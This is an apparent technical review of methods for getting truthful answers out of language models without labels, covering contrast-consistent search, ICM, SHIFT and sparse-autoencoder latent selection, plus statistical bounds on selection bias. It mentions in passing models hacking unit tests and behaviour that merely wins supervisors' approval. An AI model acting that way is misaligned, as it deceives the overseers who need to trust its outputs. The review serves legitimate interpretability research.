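The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To answer a question, the researcher averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and checks whether the average exceeds 0.5.

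If every $p$ becomes $1 - p$, a perfect detector of true statements becomes a perfect detector of false ones. Both have a loss of zero, so the loss can't be used to determine which is which. Burns and colleagues resolved this by scoring both readings on the test set and reporting the better accuracy, which uses one bit of label information per test set. This is a small case of test-set leakage. With 400 test questions, a classifier that guessed at random would average about 52% under this rule. They also describe how conjunctions could, in principle, identify the false cluster without labels. If statements A and B fall into opposite clusters, "A and B" must be false, so the cluster it falls into is the false one.

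CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that balanced their answers, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%.

### How much a pair reveals

Two texts can be true or false in four combinations. A contrast pair rules out the two in which both texts are true or both are false, so it supplies one of the two bits needed to label them. For a yes-or-no question, this bit requires no labelling, because exactly one of the two answers is true. Contrast sets used for steering, however, require somebody to know which texts show the concept.

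Some of the pairs in the CCS study required labels, however. DBpedia, one of the datasets, sorts texts into 14 topics. A question offering two topics has a correct answer only if one of them is the true topic, and whoever writes the question needs the label to ensure that. Burns and colleagues also balanced the answers in each dataset, which requires labels too.

The balance matters because of the normalisation step. Suppose truth adds a vector $t$ to the activations of true statements and $-t$ to those of false ones, and the correct answer is yes for a share $q$ of the questions. After the means are gone, the variance that truth contributes to the pair differences is

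$$16\,q(1-q)\,\|t\|^2$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is 36% of its value in a balanced set, and with $q = 0.99$ it is 4%. If every answer is yes, all the "yes" texts are true, and subtracting their mean removes the representation of truth along with that of the word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that CCS may unintentionally depend on balanced data, in which case it is not truly unsupervised.

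Later results only partly fit this account. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained CCS and PCA probes to judge solutions to math problems. Training only on correct solutions made both types of probe much worse, as the formula predicts, but training only on incorrect solutions did not. The second result surprised the researchers.

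### Pairs or consistency?

Burns and colleagues also ran PCA on the differences between paired activations. PCA has no consistency term, but it was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that the contrast pairs therefore accounted for most of the performance, and that CCS's new loss contributed little.

A short calculation shows why the two methods behave alike. For a direction $w$, let $a = w \cdot \tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $b = w \cdot \tilde\phi(x^-)$. Both average zero after normalisation, so

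$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA maximises this variance, so it favours much the same directions as CCS.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. They also proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

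$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1. The property fits the loss perfectly whether or not it has anything to do with the answers. A second theorem shows that, for a symmetrical version of the loss, any probe can be altered to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss.

These proofs don't show that training will find an arbitrary property. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and the optimiser may settle on a different one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the methods find in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and k-means clustering then separated the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance. CCS often did the same,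 depending on its random starting point.

Both texts in a pair contained the same added word, but subtracting one activation from the other cancels only what the word adds equally to both. If "Banana" changes how the model processes the final "positive" or "negative", that effect remains after subtraction.

In a more realistic test, the prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A third test used topic classification. The prompt stated that Alice always answers wrongly about companies but did not give her opinion on the text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, though PCA and k-means remained accurate. A supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained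 information about the correct answer.

Labels can also influence the wording of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues saw no principled reason to prefer that prompt except its higher test accuracy, and choosing it for that reason would use labels. The differences were less systematic in the other models they tried.

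### Replies and repairs

The best evidence for CCS is that its directions carry over between tasks. Burns and colleagues trained it on Amazon reviews and tested it across their datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. A direction for an accidental feature of the reviews would be unlikely to work on questions about common sense or logical inference. This suggests that truth, or something closely related to it, is prominent in ordinary benchmark data, but it does not show that truth will remain prominent when another feature competes with it.

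According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has also replied that only a few features in a model are likely to behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and identify the right one. Choosing among eight candidates, for example, would take only three bits of outside information. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would satisfy negation consistency about as well as the model's own knowledge. They also concede that the probe in their Alice test may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than an opinion.

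*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes to fix this by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which removes a feature such as "Banana" along with the cluster mean. This can remove a distracting feature that forms clear clusters, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not be truth. Canavan and colleagues tried the method in preliminary tests and did not think it changed their conclusions about how hard the problem is.

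### Eliciting answers without labels since 2025

More recent work searches for a set of answers instead of a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a language model labels a dataset $D$ and the researchers then fine-tune the model on its own labels. The algorithm looks for labels with a high score

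$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how confidently the model predicts each label when given all the others as examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both marked true. The search usually starts with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also accepts some that lower it, but less and less often as the search proceeds.

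Mutual predictability was meant to answer the objection that many features satisfy logical consistency. The results were strong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Fine-tuned on human or benchmark labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

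Wen and colleagues gave the CCS baseline more label information than they gave their new method, because they reported CCS's best accuracy over all layers and both signs. They set $\alpha$ without any validation data, lowering it only when the search was too slow.

On TruthfulQA, though, labels may have entered through the consistency rule. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, report that the dataset's consistency groups came from the correct labels. Answers with the same correct label had to receive the same label, even when they contradicted each other. If four cities were all wrong answers to one question, the algorithm had to mark all four true or all four false, so once it recognised one as wrong, it had to mark the other three false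 too. This would be hidden supervision, though it seems unintended. To check for accidental training on labels, Wen and colleagues reran ICM on a copy of the data without them, but if that copy still contained the groups, the check would miss the labels encoded there.

The leak does not explain the other two tasks. On those, Shrivastava and colleagues used a much simpler method, fine-tuning on the model's direct answers after removing contradictions, and did nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example scored within one percentage point of a prompt with several correctly labelled ones. Much of the success on these benchmarks therefore seems to come more from showing the model the form of the task and enforcing consistency than from mutual predictability. The advantage of correct labels grew with more data. On the full training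 sets for GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

The task description also contributes information. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a model judges whether honesty is more harmless than lying and whether writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Reversing every answer leaves the set equally consistent, but the model's understanding of the word "harmless" makes one version more probable. This solves the sign problem that CCS left open. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked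 the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. They accept in their online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that people must still specify the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, calls the optimisation unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

Canavan and colleagues tested simpler relatives of ICM alongside CCS and PCA, on data meant to resemble real uses more closely. Adding a character's agreement to mathematics solutions, as in the Alice test, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Changing the tense lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for most methods. Their evaluation also used labels in places, as the table shows.

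| Choice | CCS, original study | ICM | 2026 stress tests (probes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs or groups | Some two-way topic questions needed the true topic | TruthfulQA groups reportedly came from correct labels | Labels ensured one correct and one incorrect solution per mathematics problem |
| Layer | Last layer, no labels | Not needed | Best CCS performance on unmodified mathematics data |
| Sign | Better of two test accuracies | Meaning of the words in the prompt | Higher AUROC |

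These choices favour the unsupervised probes, so they make the failures in the stress tests more convincing.

### Changing the pairs

A researcher can check how much the pairing contributes by building a second set of pairs from the same texts for a different concept, while keeping the model, layer and algorithm the same. The researcher then compares the directions from the two sets and scores each on labels for both concepts, using those labels only for measurement.

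If each direction detects the concept that its pairs were built for, the choice of pairs determined what the method found. The method can still be unsupervised in the sense that it needs no labels for the correct answers. A researcher using CCS can write "yes" and "no" after a question without knowing which is right, but has already decided to look for truth. Finding truth this way is useful for questions whose answers nobody can check, but it isn't evidence that the method would have picked out truth without that decision.

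If both sets of pairs give the same direction, one feature dominates the data and the pairs don't specify the concept. Canavan and colleagues came close to running this test on political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt was about the accuracy of the same statements, this was still true of every method except the ensembles of PCA probes.

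## Does picking features by hand or by language model count as supervision?

Researchers often choose a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and deciding what it responds to, rather than by scoring it against labelled texts. A language model can do the same. Both methods use knowledge about the concept that was not used to train the SAE, so a fair comparison has to give the baseline that knowledge too.

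### What labels, words and judgements convey

Outside information can enter as labels on examples, as a description of the concept in words, or as a judgement of a latent by someone who has seen its top-activating texts.

| Information | Typical cost | What it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on examples | One decision per text | At most one bit per yes-or-no label, and nothing about how two concepts differ if they always occur together |
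| The concept in words | A phrase or a few keywords | Whatever the reader, human or machine, already knows about the concept |
| Judgements of latents | Reading a page of examples per latent | At most one bit per keep-or-drop decision, and only about distinctions that the SAE makes and its top texts reveal |

The weakness of labels matters most when two concepts coincide, as in the biased biographies of the SCR measure described earlier, where every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. Let $y_i$ be the profession in text $i$ and $g_i$ the gender, both coded as 0 or 1. Then $y_i = g_i$ throughout, and any classifier $f$ has the same loss on both:

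$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i) = \sum_i \ell(f(x_i),\, g_i)$$

A researcher could not specify the concept they want with even a million such labels, but could do so with the single word "profession" if something in the pipeline can interpret it.

### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put a person in that position in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), removes the latents that a person considers irrelevant to a classifier's task. They tested it on such biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Their "ambiguous" training set contained only male professors and female nurses. They measured the result on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

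They first trained a linear classifier $C$ on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over each biography. They then estimated how much the classifier relied on each latent, using SAEs attached throughout the model. The effect of latent $j$ on a biography $x$ is the rise in loss when the latent is set to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_j(x) = m(x \mid h_j = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

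The researchers examined the 67 latents that passed their threshold. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a public text collection, and looked at which output words changed most in probability when they removed the latent. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including one that fired on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a latent that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They then set the 55 latents to zero and, in one version, retrained the linear classifier on the ambiguous set.

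The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in per cent. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 on gender. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Method | Information beyond the ambiguous labels | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
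| Concept bottleneck | 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 67 judgements | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 67 judgements | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with labels | Gender labels on balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | Gender labels on balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | Profession labels on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

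The concept bottleneck uses keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure" instead of an SAE. It measures how similar a biography's activation is to the activations for these keywords, and trains a classifier on those similarities alone. This produced about four-fifths of the improvement that SHIFT achieved before retraining.

In the rows for latents and neurons chosen with labels, gender labels replace the person's judgements, and the 55 units that contribute most to accuracy on gender are removed. For latents, this tied with SHIFT on average but did worse on the worst group, so the person's judgements helped at least as much as gender labels used in this way. Those judgements also depended on the SAE. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

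### Does the person supply the missing labels?

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT needs no disambiguating labels, meaning labels on texts where the wanted and unwanted signals predict different classes. This is literally true, since the only other data they used to interpret the latents was unlabelled text from the Pile. Avoiding the need for such labels would also be useful, because some tasks cannot provide them. For instance, the examples of each class may come from different sources, or a model's supervisors may be unable to tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely wins their approval.

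A person who rejects a latent for female pronouns supplies essentially the same information as the missing labels would, that gender is not the target. This takes less labelling work, because one decision about a latent covers every text on which it fires, and nobody has to find and label a male nurse. But in either case the information has to come from outside the training data. Marks and colleagues are open about the person's role, and they reserve the word "unsupervised" for a separate pipeline that finds circuits automatically. SHIFT is therefore not hidden supervision as they describe it.

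A commenter on *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks's post on the reasoning behind SHIFT, made the narrower point that reading the Pile may have helped the judges distinguish the two kinds of latent. Some texts in the Pile do not pair gender and profession as the ambiguous biographies do. Marks replied that the biographies would probably have been enough. They could not rule out a latent that fires on female pronouns only when the pronouns refer to a nurse, but such a latent would be strange. The reply is convincing for pronouns, and it relies on the reader's prior knowledge of which explanations are strange.

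The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tests a baseline that uses the same knowledge, namely that gender is the problem. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trains an ordinary probe on the rest. Without an SAE, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The post also tests SHIFT's 55 latents separately by layer. Removing only the 10 at the embedding layer, where the model has processed only individual tokens, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when removing only the other 45. Most of SHIFT's benefit on this task therefore seems achievable by recognising particular words.

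The deletion result comes from a probe on layer 1, whereas SHIFT's classifier used layer 4, where deletion gave only 86.5%. If layer 1 was chosen for its score on the balanced set, the baseline used labels that the task rules out.

In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks accepts that deletion is competitive, and worries that SHIFT may be "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails. He describes the experiment as a "fair fight", in which every method works under the same restrictions. He expects SHIFT would lose if competitors could collect new data that isolates gender.

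SHIFT might still help when nobody suspects a confound, since a person could notice it while reading the latents. The biography experiment did not test this, because the people judging the latents had created the confound. A better test would use judges who know only that the classifier is supposed to predict professions.

Judgement also has limits that more effort would not remove. Marks expects this approach to fail to distinguish a latent for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". Both would fire on much the same texts, so the judge would face the original problem again.

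Some later work keeps SHIFT's name or procedure but uses a different source of information to choose latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) has one version in which a language model judges the latents and another that finds them with a probe trained on gender labels, the approach Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces human judgement with a search over 1 to 200 latents, ranked by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. Results from the label-based versions cannot support the claim that SHIFT works without disambiguating labels.

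### Descriptions written by a language model

Reading thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o writes a description of a latent based on the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. A researcher looking for a concept can then search the descriptions or ask a language model to find the closest match.

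This selection requires no text labelled for the concept. Knowledge of the concept comes from the researcher's words and from the describing model, which learned about it from human writing. Under the definition used so far, the selection is unsupervised as long as nobody keeps or rejects a latent because of a labelled score. Even then, the baseline should have access to the same language model. A model that can match descriptions to concepts can also write examples of them, so a probe trained on those examples would be a fair comparison.

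Choosing latents by their descriptions can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in AxBench. Some descriptions are wrong, such as that of a latent Kantamneni and colleagues found with an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about Italy. It was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Selecting with labels can also go wrong. Another latent, supposedly for mathematical or programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks because it tracked the length of the text. A search with labels would select this latent, but a person reading its description would probably reject it.

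A latent with a convincing description can also fail to fire on similar texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested this by giving a language model texts that activate a latent, asking it to write similar passages, and checking whether the latent fired on them. Eight latents had description scores above 0.9 but never fired on the new passages. Three of them may have failed because the passages began immediately with the relevant words. Other latents had poor description scores but fired reliably on new passages and looked interpretable to a human reader.

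Top-activating texts can mislead human readers too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on sentence representations in BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for the model's own coordinates, and in 82% of those for random directions. They found one in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so they were not inventing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie far along almost any direction tend to have something in common. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions when the sentences came from three different text collections.

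### Pruning a probe by description

Kantamneni and colleagues combined label-based selection with ranking by a language model. They took three tasks on which SAE probes did badly when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts: detecting the phrase "living room", deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, and QNLI, a standard language-understanding task. For each task, they used labels to pick the eight latents with the largest difference in means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance. The researchers then trained probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

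The o1 model's prompt contained information that the training labels lacked. It described how the test texts would differ and included an instruction to rank latents lower if they seemed likely to be spurious under that change. In the living-room task, where the test texts were in French, a baseline with the same hint might have been trained on a few translated sentences.

The two gains mentioned earlier, 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for QNLI, came from cutting eight latents to one. For the politician task, the main text says that AUROC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning. This is almost certainly a slip for "decreases", because the text concludes from the change that the task needs all eight latents, the figure caption says that two datasets improve and one does not, and the appendix says that pruning failed on this task. The loss would then be larger than either gain.

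The individual rankings for the living-room task are also mixed:

| Rank by o1 | Description (shortened) | AUROC on French texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 0.640 |
| 2 | Locations, especially indoor spaces | 0.618 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.474 |
| 4 | Locations within a house | 0.621 |
| 5 | Places and attractions in travel | 0.453 |
| 6 | Numbers and measurements | 0.540 |
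| 7 | Technical terms | 0.451 |
| 8 | Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.648 |

The latent that o1 ranked last had the highest AUROC. The rank correlation between o1's order and AUROC is only about 0.17, but rises to 0.75 without that latent. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the latent's description may be poor or that the test set may contain a spurious cue. With eight latents and three tasks, the experiment shows that a language model's judgement can add something to labels, but gives little idea of how often it will.

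### Showcase examples and random samples

Papers often introduce an SAE through a few striking latents. Ten good examples from a dictionary of 131,072 latents prove only that at least ten exist, or 0.008% of the total. That may be enough if the paper claims only that SAEs can find such latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects to the broader claim that SAEs "produce interpretable features", and points out that even individually interpretable latents may not be clearly distinct from one another.

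A random sample of latents supports an estimate for the whole dictionary. If 10% of 128 randomly chosen latents make no sense to a reader, the true share is probably within about five percentage points of that. *Llama Scope* randomly sampled 128 latents from each of six SAEs, and a manual check of some of them found about 10% uninterpretable. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also blinded its raters, who compared two SAE designs without knowing which SAE or layer each latent came from.

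Latents chosen for a task tend to be easier to read than average ones. In the SHIFT study, human raters gave random latents a mean interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the 30 latents that most affected the biography classifier. The person judging latents in SHIFT therefore had unusually clear ones to work with. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a smaller difference when grouping companies by their descriptions: 62% of all latents were interpretable, compared with 77% to 80% of the 1% that mattered to the most groups. Neither study chose these latents for being easy to read, so examples from a successful application can make the whole dictionary seem more interpretable than it is, even without cherry-picking.

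A random sample represents only the pool it came from. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rated 30 random latents per SAE but left out those that never fired in 100,000 inputs. *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 latents at random from those that passed filters on activation strength and number of contexts, and it calls this filtered pool the interpretable features before scoring any of them. These exclusions can be sensible, but readers need to know how many latents they removed.

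*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how such a choice changed a result. The researchers tested whether latents that reappear across training runs are easier to interpret. Their first comparison found no difference, because it drew both groups from latents that fire often, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable. They then compared latents that fire less often. Because they reported the first attempt, readers can see that they chose the new frequency range after a null result.

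Automated scores don't make a list of the best latents much more dependable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they changed only the random draw of example texts, the top-10 and top-20 lists from different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less, on three of four scoring methods. With roughly 250 latents in each experiment, two unrelated top-10 lists would share 0.4 latents on average. The average scores stayed fairly stable, so they didn't reveal the problem. A showcase chosen by score may therefore consist largely of latents that scored well by chance in one draw, and another team repeating the procedure would probably choose different ones.

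Readers may be unable to detect deliberate selection afterwards. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the provider's own stated criterion. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not detect cherry-picking, partly because a provider can choose an explanation first and then name a reasonable criterion that ranks it first. A researcher could do the same with latents. In the invented cooking example earlier, difference in means, AUROC and F1 each ranked a different latent first, so a researcher who favoured any of those three latents could justify the choice by reporting the score that ranked it first.

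## How good a latent can a search find by chance?

Fixing the ranking score in advance stops a researcher from trying several and choosing a favourable one. But when a search covers tens of thousands of latents and uses few labelled texts, some latents will still match the labels by chance.

### Lucky latents

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents that have nothing to do with the concept, and each fires on any given text with probability one half, independently of the others. A latent then matches $n$ labels perfectly with probability $2^{-n}$. With 10 and 20 labelled texts, the expected number of perfect latents is

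$$65{,}536 \times 2^{-10} = 64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 65{,}536 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.06$$

With ten texts, the researcher would find dozens of latents that are perfect detectors only by chance, while with 20, finding even one would be surprising. The expected number doubles in both cases if the researcher also accepts latents that fire only on the negative texts.

Real latents usually fire on far fewer than half of all texts. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of texts and there are five texts of each class, it separates the classes perfectly with probability $p^5(1-p)^5$. This probability shrinks quickly as $p$ falls, but partial matches remain common. The table gives the expected number of useless latents, out of 65,536, that fire on some of the five positive texts and none of the negative ones.

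| Share of texts on which each latent fires | All five positives (AUROC 1) | At least three (AUROC 0.8 or more) | At least two (AUROC 0.7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 1,024 | 1,664 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 331 | 3,152 |
| 1% | 0.000006 | 0.6 | 61 |

A perfect score from a rarely firing latent is therefore strong evidence even with ten texts, while a score of 0.7 is almost no evidence. What counts as rare is the share of texts in which the latent fires, which depends on how the researcher combines its activations across tokens. Taking the highest activation in each text can make a sparse latent close to a coin flip on long texts. If its firings are independent, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and half of 700-token texts.

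Correlation between latents leaves these expected numbers unchanged but makes the outcome less predictable. If the 65,536 latents were really 1,024 distinct ones with 64 copies each, a search with ten texts would still find 64 perfect latents on average, but 37% of the time it would find none. SAEs often split one concept among several similar latents, so a dictionary offers fewer separate chances of a lucky match than it has latents. Correlation between texts makes lucky matches more likely, because ten texts written from two templates are little harder to match by chance than two texts.

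### How far the winning score can mislead

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured accuracy is likely to stray from the truth. For one latent with a fixed threshold, let $A_j$ be its true accuracy and $\hat{A}_j$ its accuracy on $n$ independent labelled texts. Then

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{A}_j - A_j| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

The chance that at least one of $m$ latents strays this far is at most $m$ times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every latent's measured accuracy lies within

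$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. This includes whichever latent the search selects. The table uses $\delta = 0.05$, with the number of training texts per concept in AxBench and the largest number in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

| Latents searched | Margin with 144 texts | Margin with 1,024 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.042 |
| 65,536 | 0.23 | 0.085 |
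| 1,048,576 | 0.25 | 0.093 |

The margin for a search over 65,536 latents is only twice the margin for a single latent chosen in advance. A dictionary 16 times larger adds little more, because the margin depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. The number of labelled texts matters much more, and adding texts shrinks the margin. Trying 19 thresholds per latent, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, multiplies $m$ by 19 and raises the margin at 144 texts from 0.23 to 0.25.

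These margins apply to accuracy on the texts used in the search. AxBench avoids the bias by scoring its latents on separate evaluation texts, but this doesn't show whether the search missed a better latent. If every measured accuracy is within $t$ of the true accuracy, the selected latent may be up to $2t$ less accurate than the best latent in the dictionary. This maximum loss is 0.45 with 144 texts and 0.17 with 1,024, though the usual loss should be much smaller.

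### Selection bias as information

The union bound treats every search over $m$ latents alike. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that depends on how the researcher made the choice. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ be the measured scores, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$ their true values and $T$ the number of the one that the researcher reports. If each score is an average over $n$ independent examples, then

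$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;\phi)}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of a single example's contribution, and is at most one half when the score is accuracy. $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information, in natural-log units, between the choice and the measured scores. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the chance errors in those scores.

A researcher who picks a latent using separate data has $I = 0$, so the reported score has no selection bias. If all the latents are equally useless and the researcher reports the best score, $I = \ln m$. Accuracy is then inflated on average by at most $\sqrt{\ln m / 2n}$, which for 65,536 latents is 0.20 with 144 texts and 0.07 with 1,024. Russo and Zou show that the bound is nearly exact in this case when the scores are independent and normally distributed and $m$ is large. For the average of the $m_0$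 best scores, they replace $\ln m$ with $\ln(m/m_0)$. Averaging the top 50 scores instead of reporting the best would lower the limit at 144 texts only from 0.20 to 0.16.

Most real searches fall between these extremes. If one latent is far better than the rest, almost any sample of texts will lead to the same choice, so the choice depends little on chance errors and the bias is small. This is probably true of a search for a latent that detects French text. The bias is probably larger in a search for harmful intent, where many mediocre latents have similar scores.

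Coarse choices also use little information. In an example from Russo and Zou, an analyst looking for genes linked to weight loss first plots average gene activity at three points in time, then drops the genes that are barely active, and finally picks the gene with the highest correlation. Russo and Zou expect the first step to add much less bias than the last. Kantamneni and colleagues chose L0 in a way that resembles the first step, which supports their view that the leakage was slight. Tuning settings by hand is an analysis with many stages. Smith (2017) reviews similar results for such analyses in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, where limiting the information that earlier stages reveal controls the bias in later ones.

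The bound assumes that extreme scores are rare. Accuracy and AUROC satisfy this because they lie between 0 and 1, but a difference in mean latent values may not, because a few huge activations can dominate it. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the approach to heavy-tailed measurements by using other measures of dependence in place of mutual information.

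### The bit count, and the case for selection

A choice among $m$ options can carry at most $\log_2 m$ bits. Naming one latent or a set of 16 therefore takes

$$\log_2 65{,}536 = 16 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 \binom{131{,}072}{16} \approx 228 \text{ bits}$$

and naming 128 latents out of 131,072 takes about 1,460. Each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. Ten labels are thus at least six bits short of identifying one latent among 65,536, and $2^6$ is the 64 tied latents in the coin-flip example. According to *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016), Dwork and colleagues had proved guarantees against overfitting for any procedure whose output has a short enough description, and the name of a latent is a very short one.

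A dense probe can fit far more labellings than a search over single latents can. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, and a linear classifier with that many weights can generally reproduce any of the $2^{1024}$ possible labellings of 1,024 texts, including a random one. Choosing one of 65,536 latents with fixed thresholds can produce at most $2^{16}$ of them.

The best defence of selecting latents with labels is that sixteen bits are enough to pick a direction from the dictionary but far too few to construct one in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If the chosen latent detects the concept well on new texts, training without labels produced its direction, and the labels were used only to find it.

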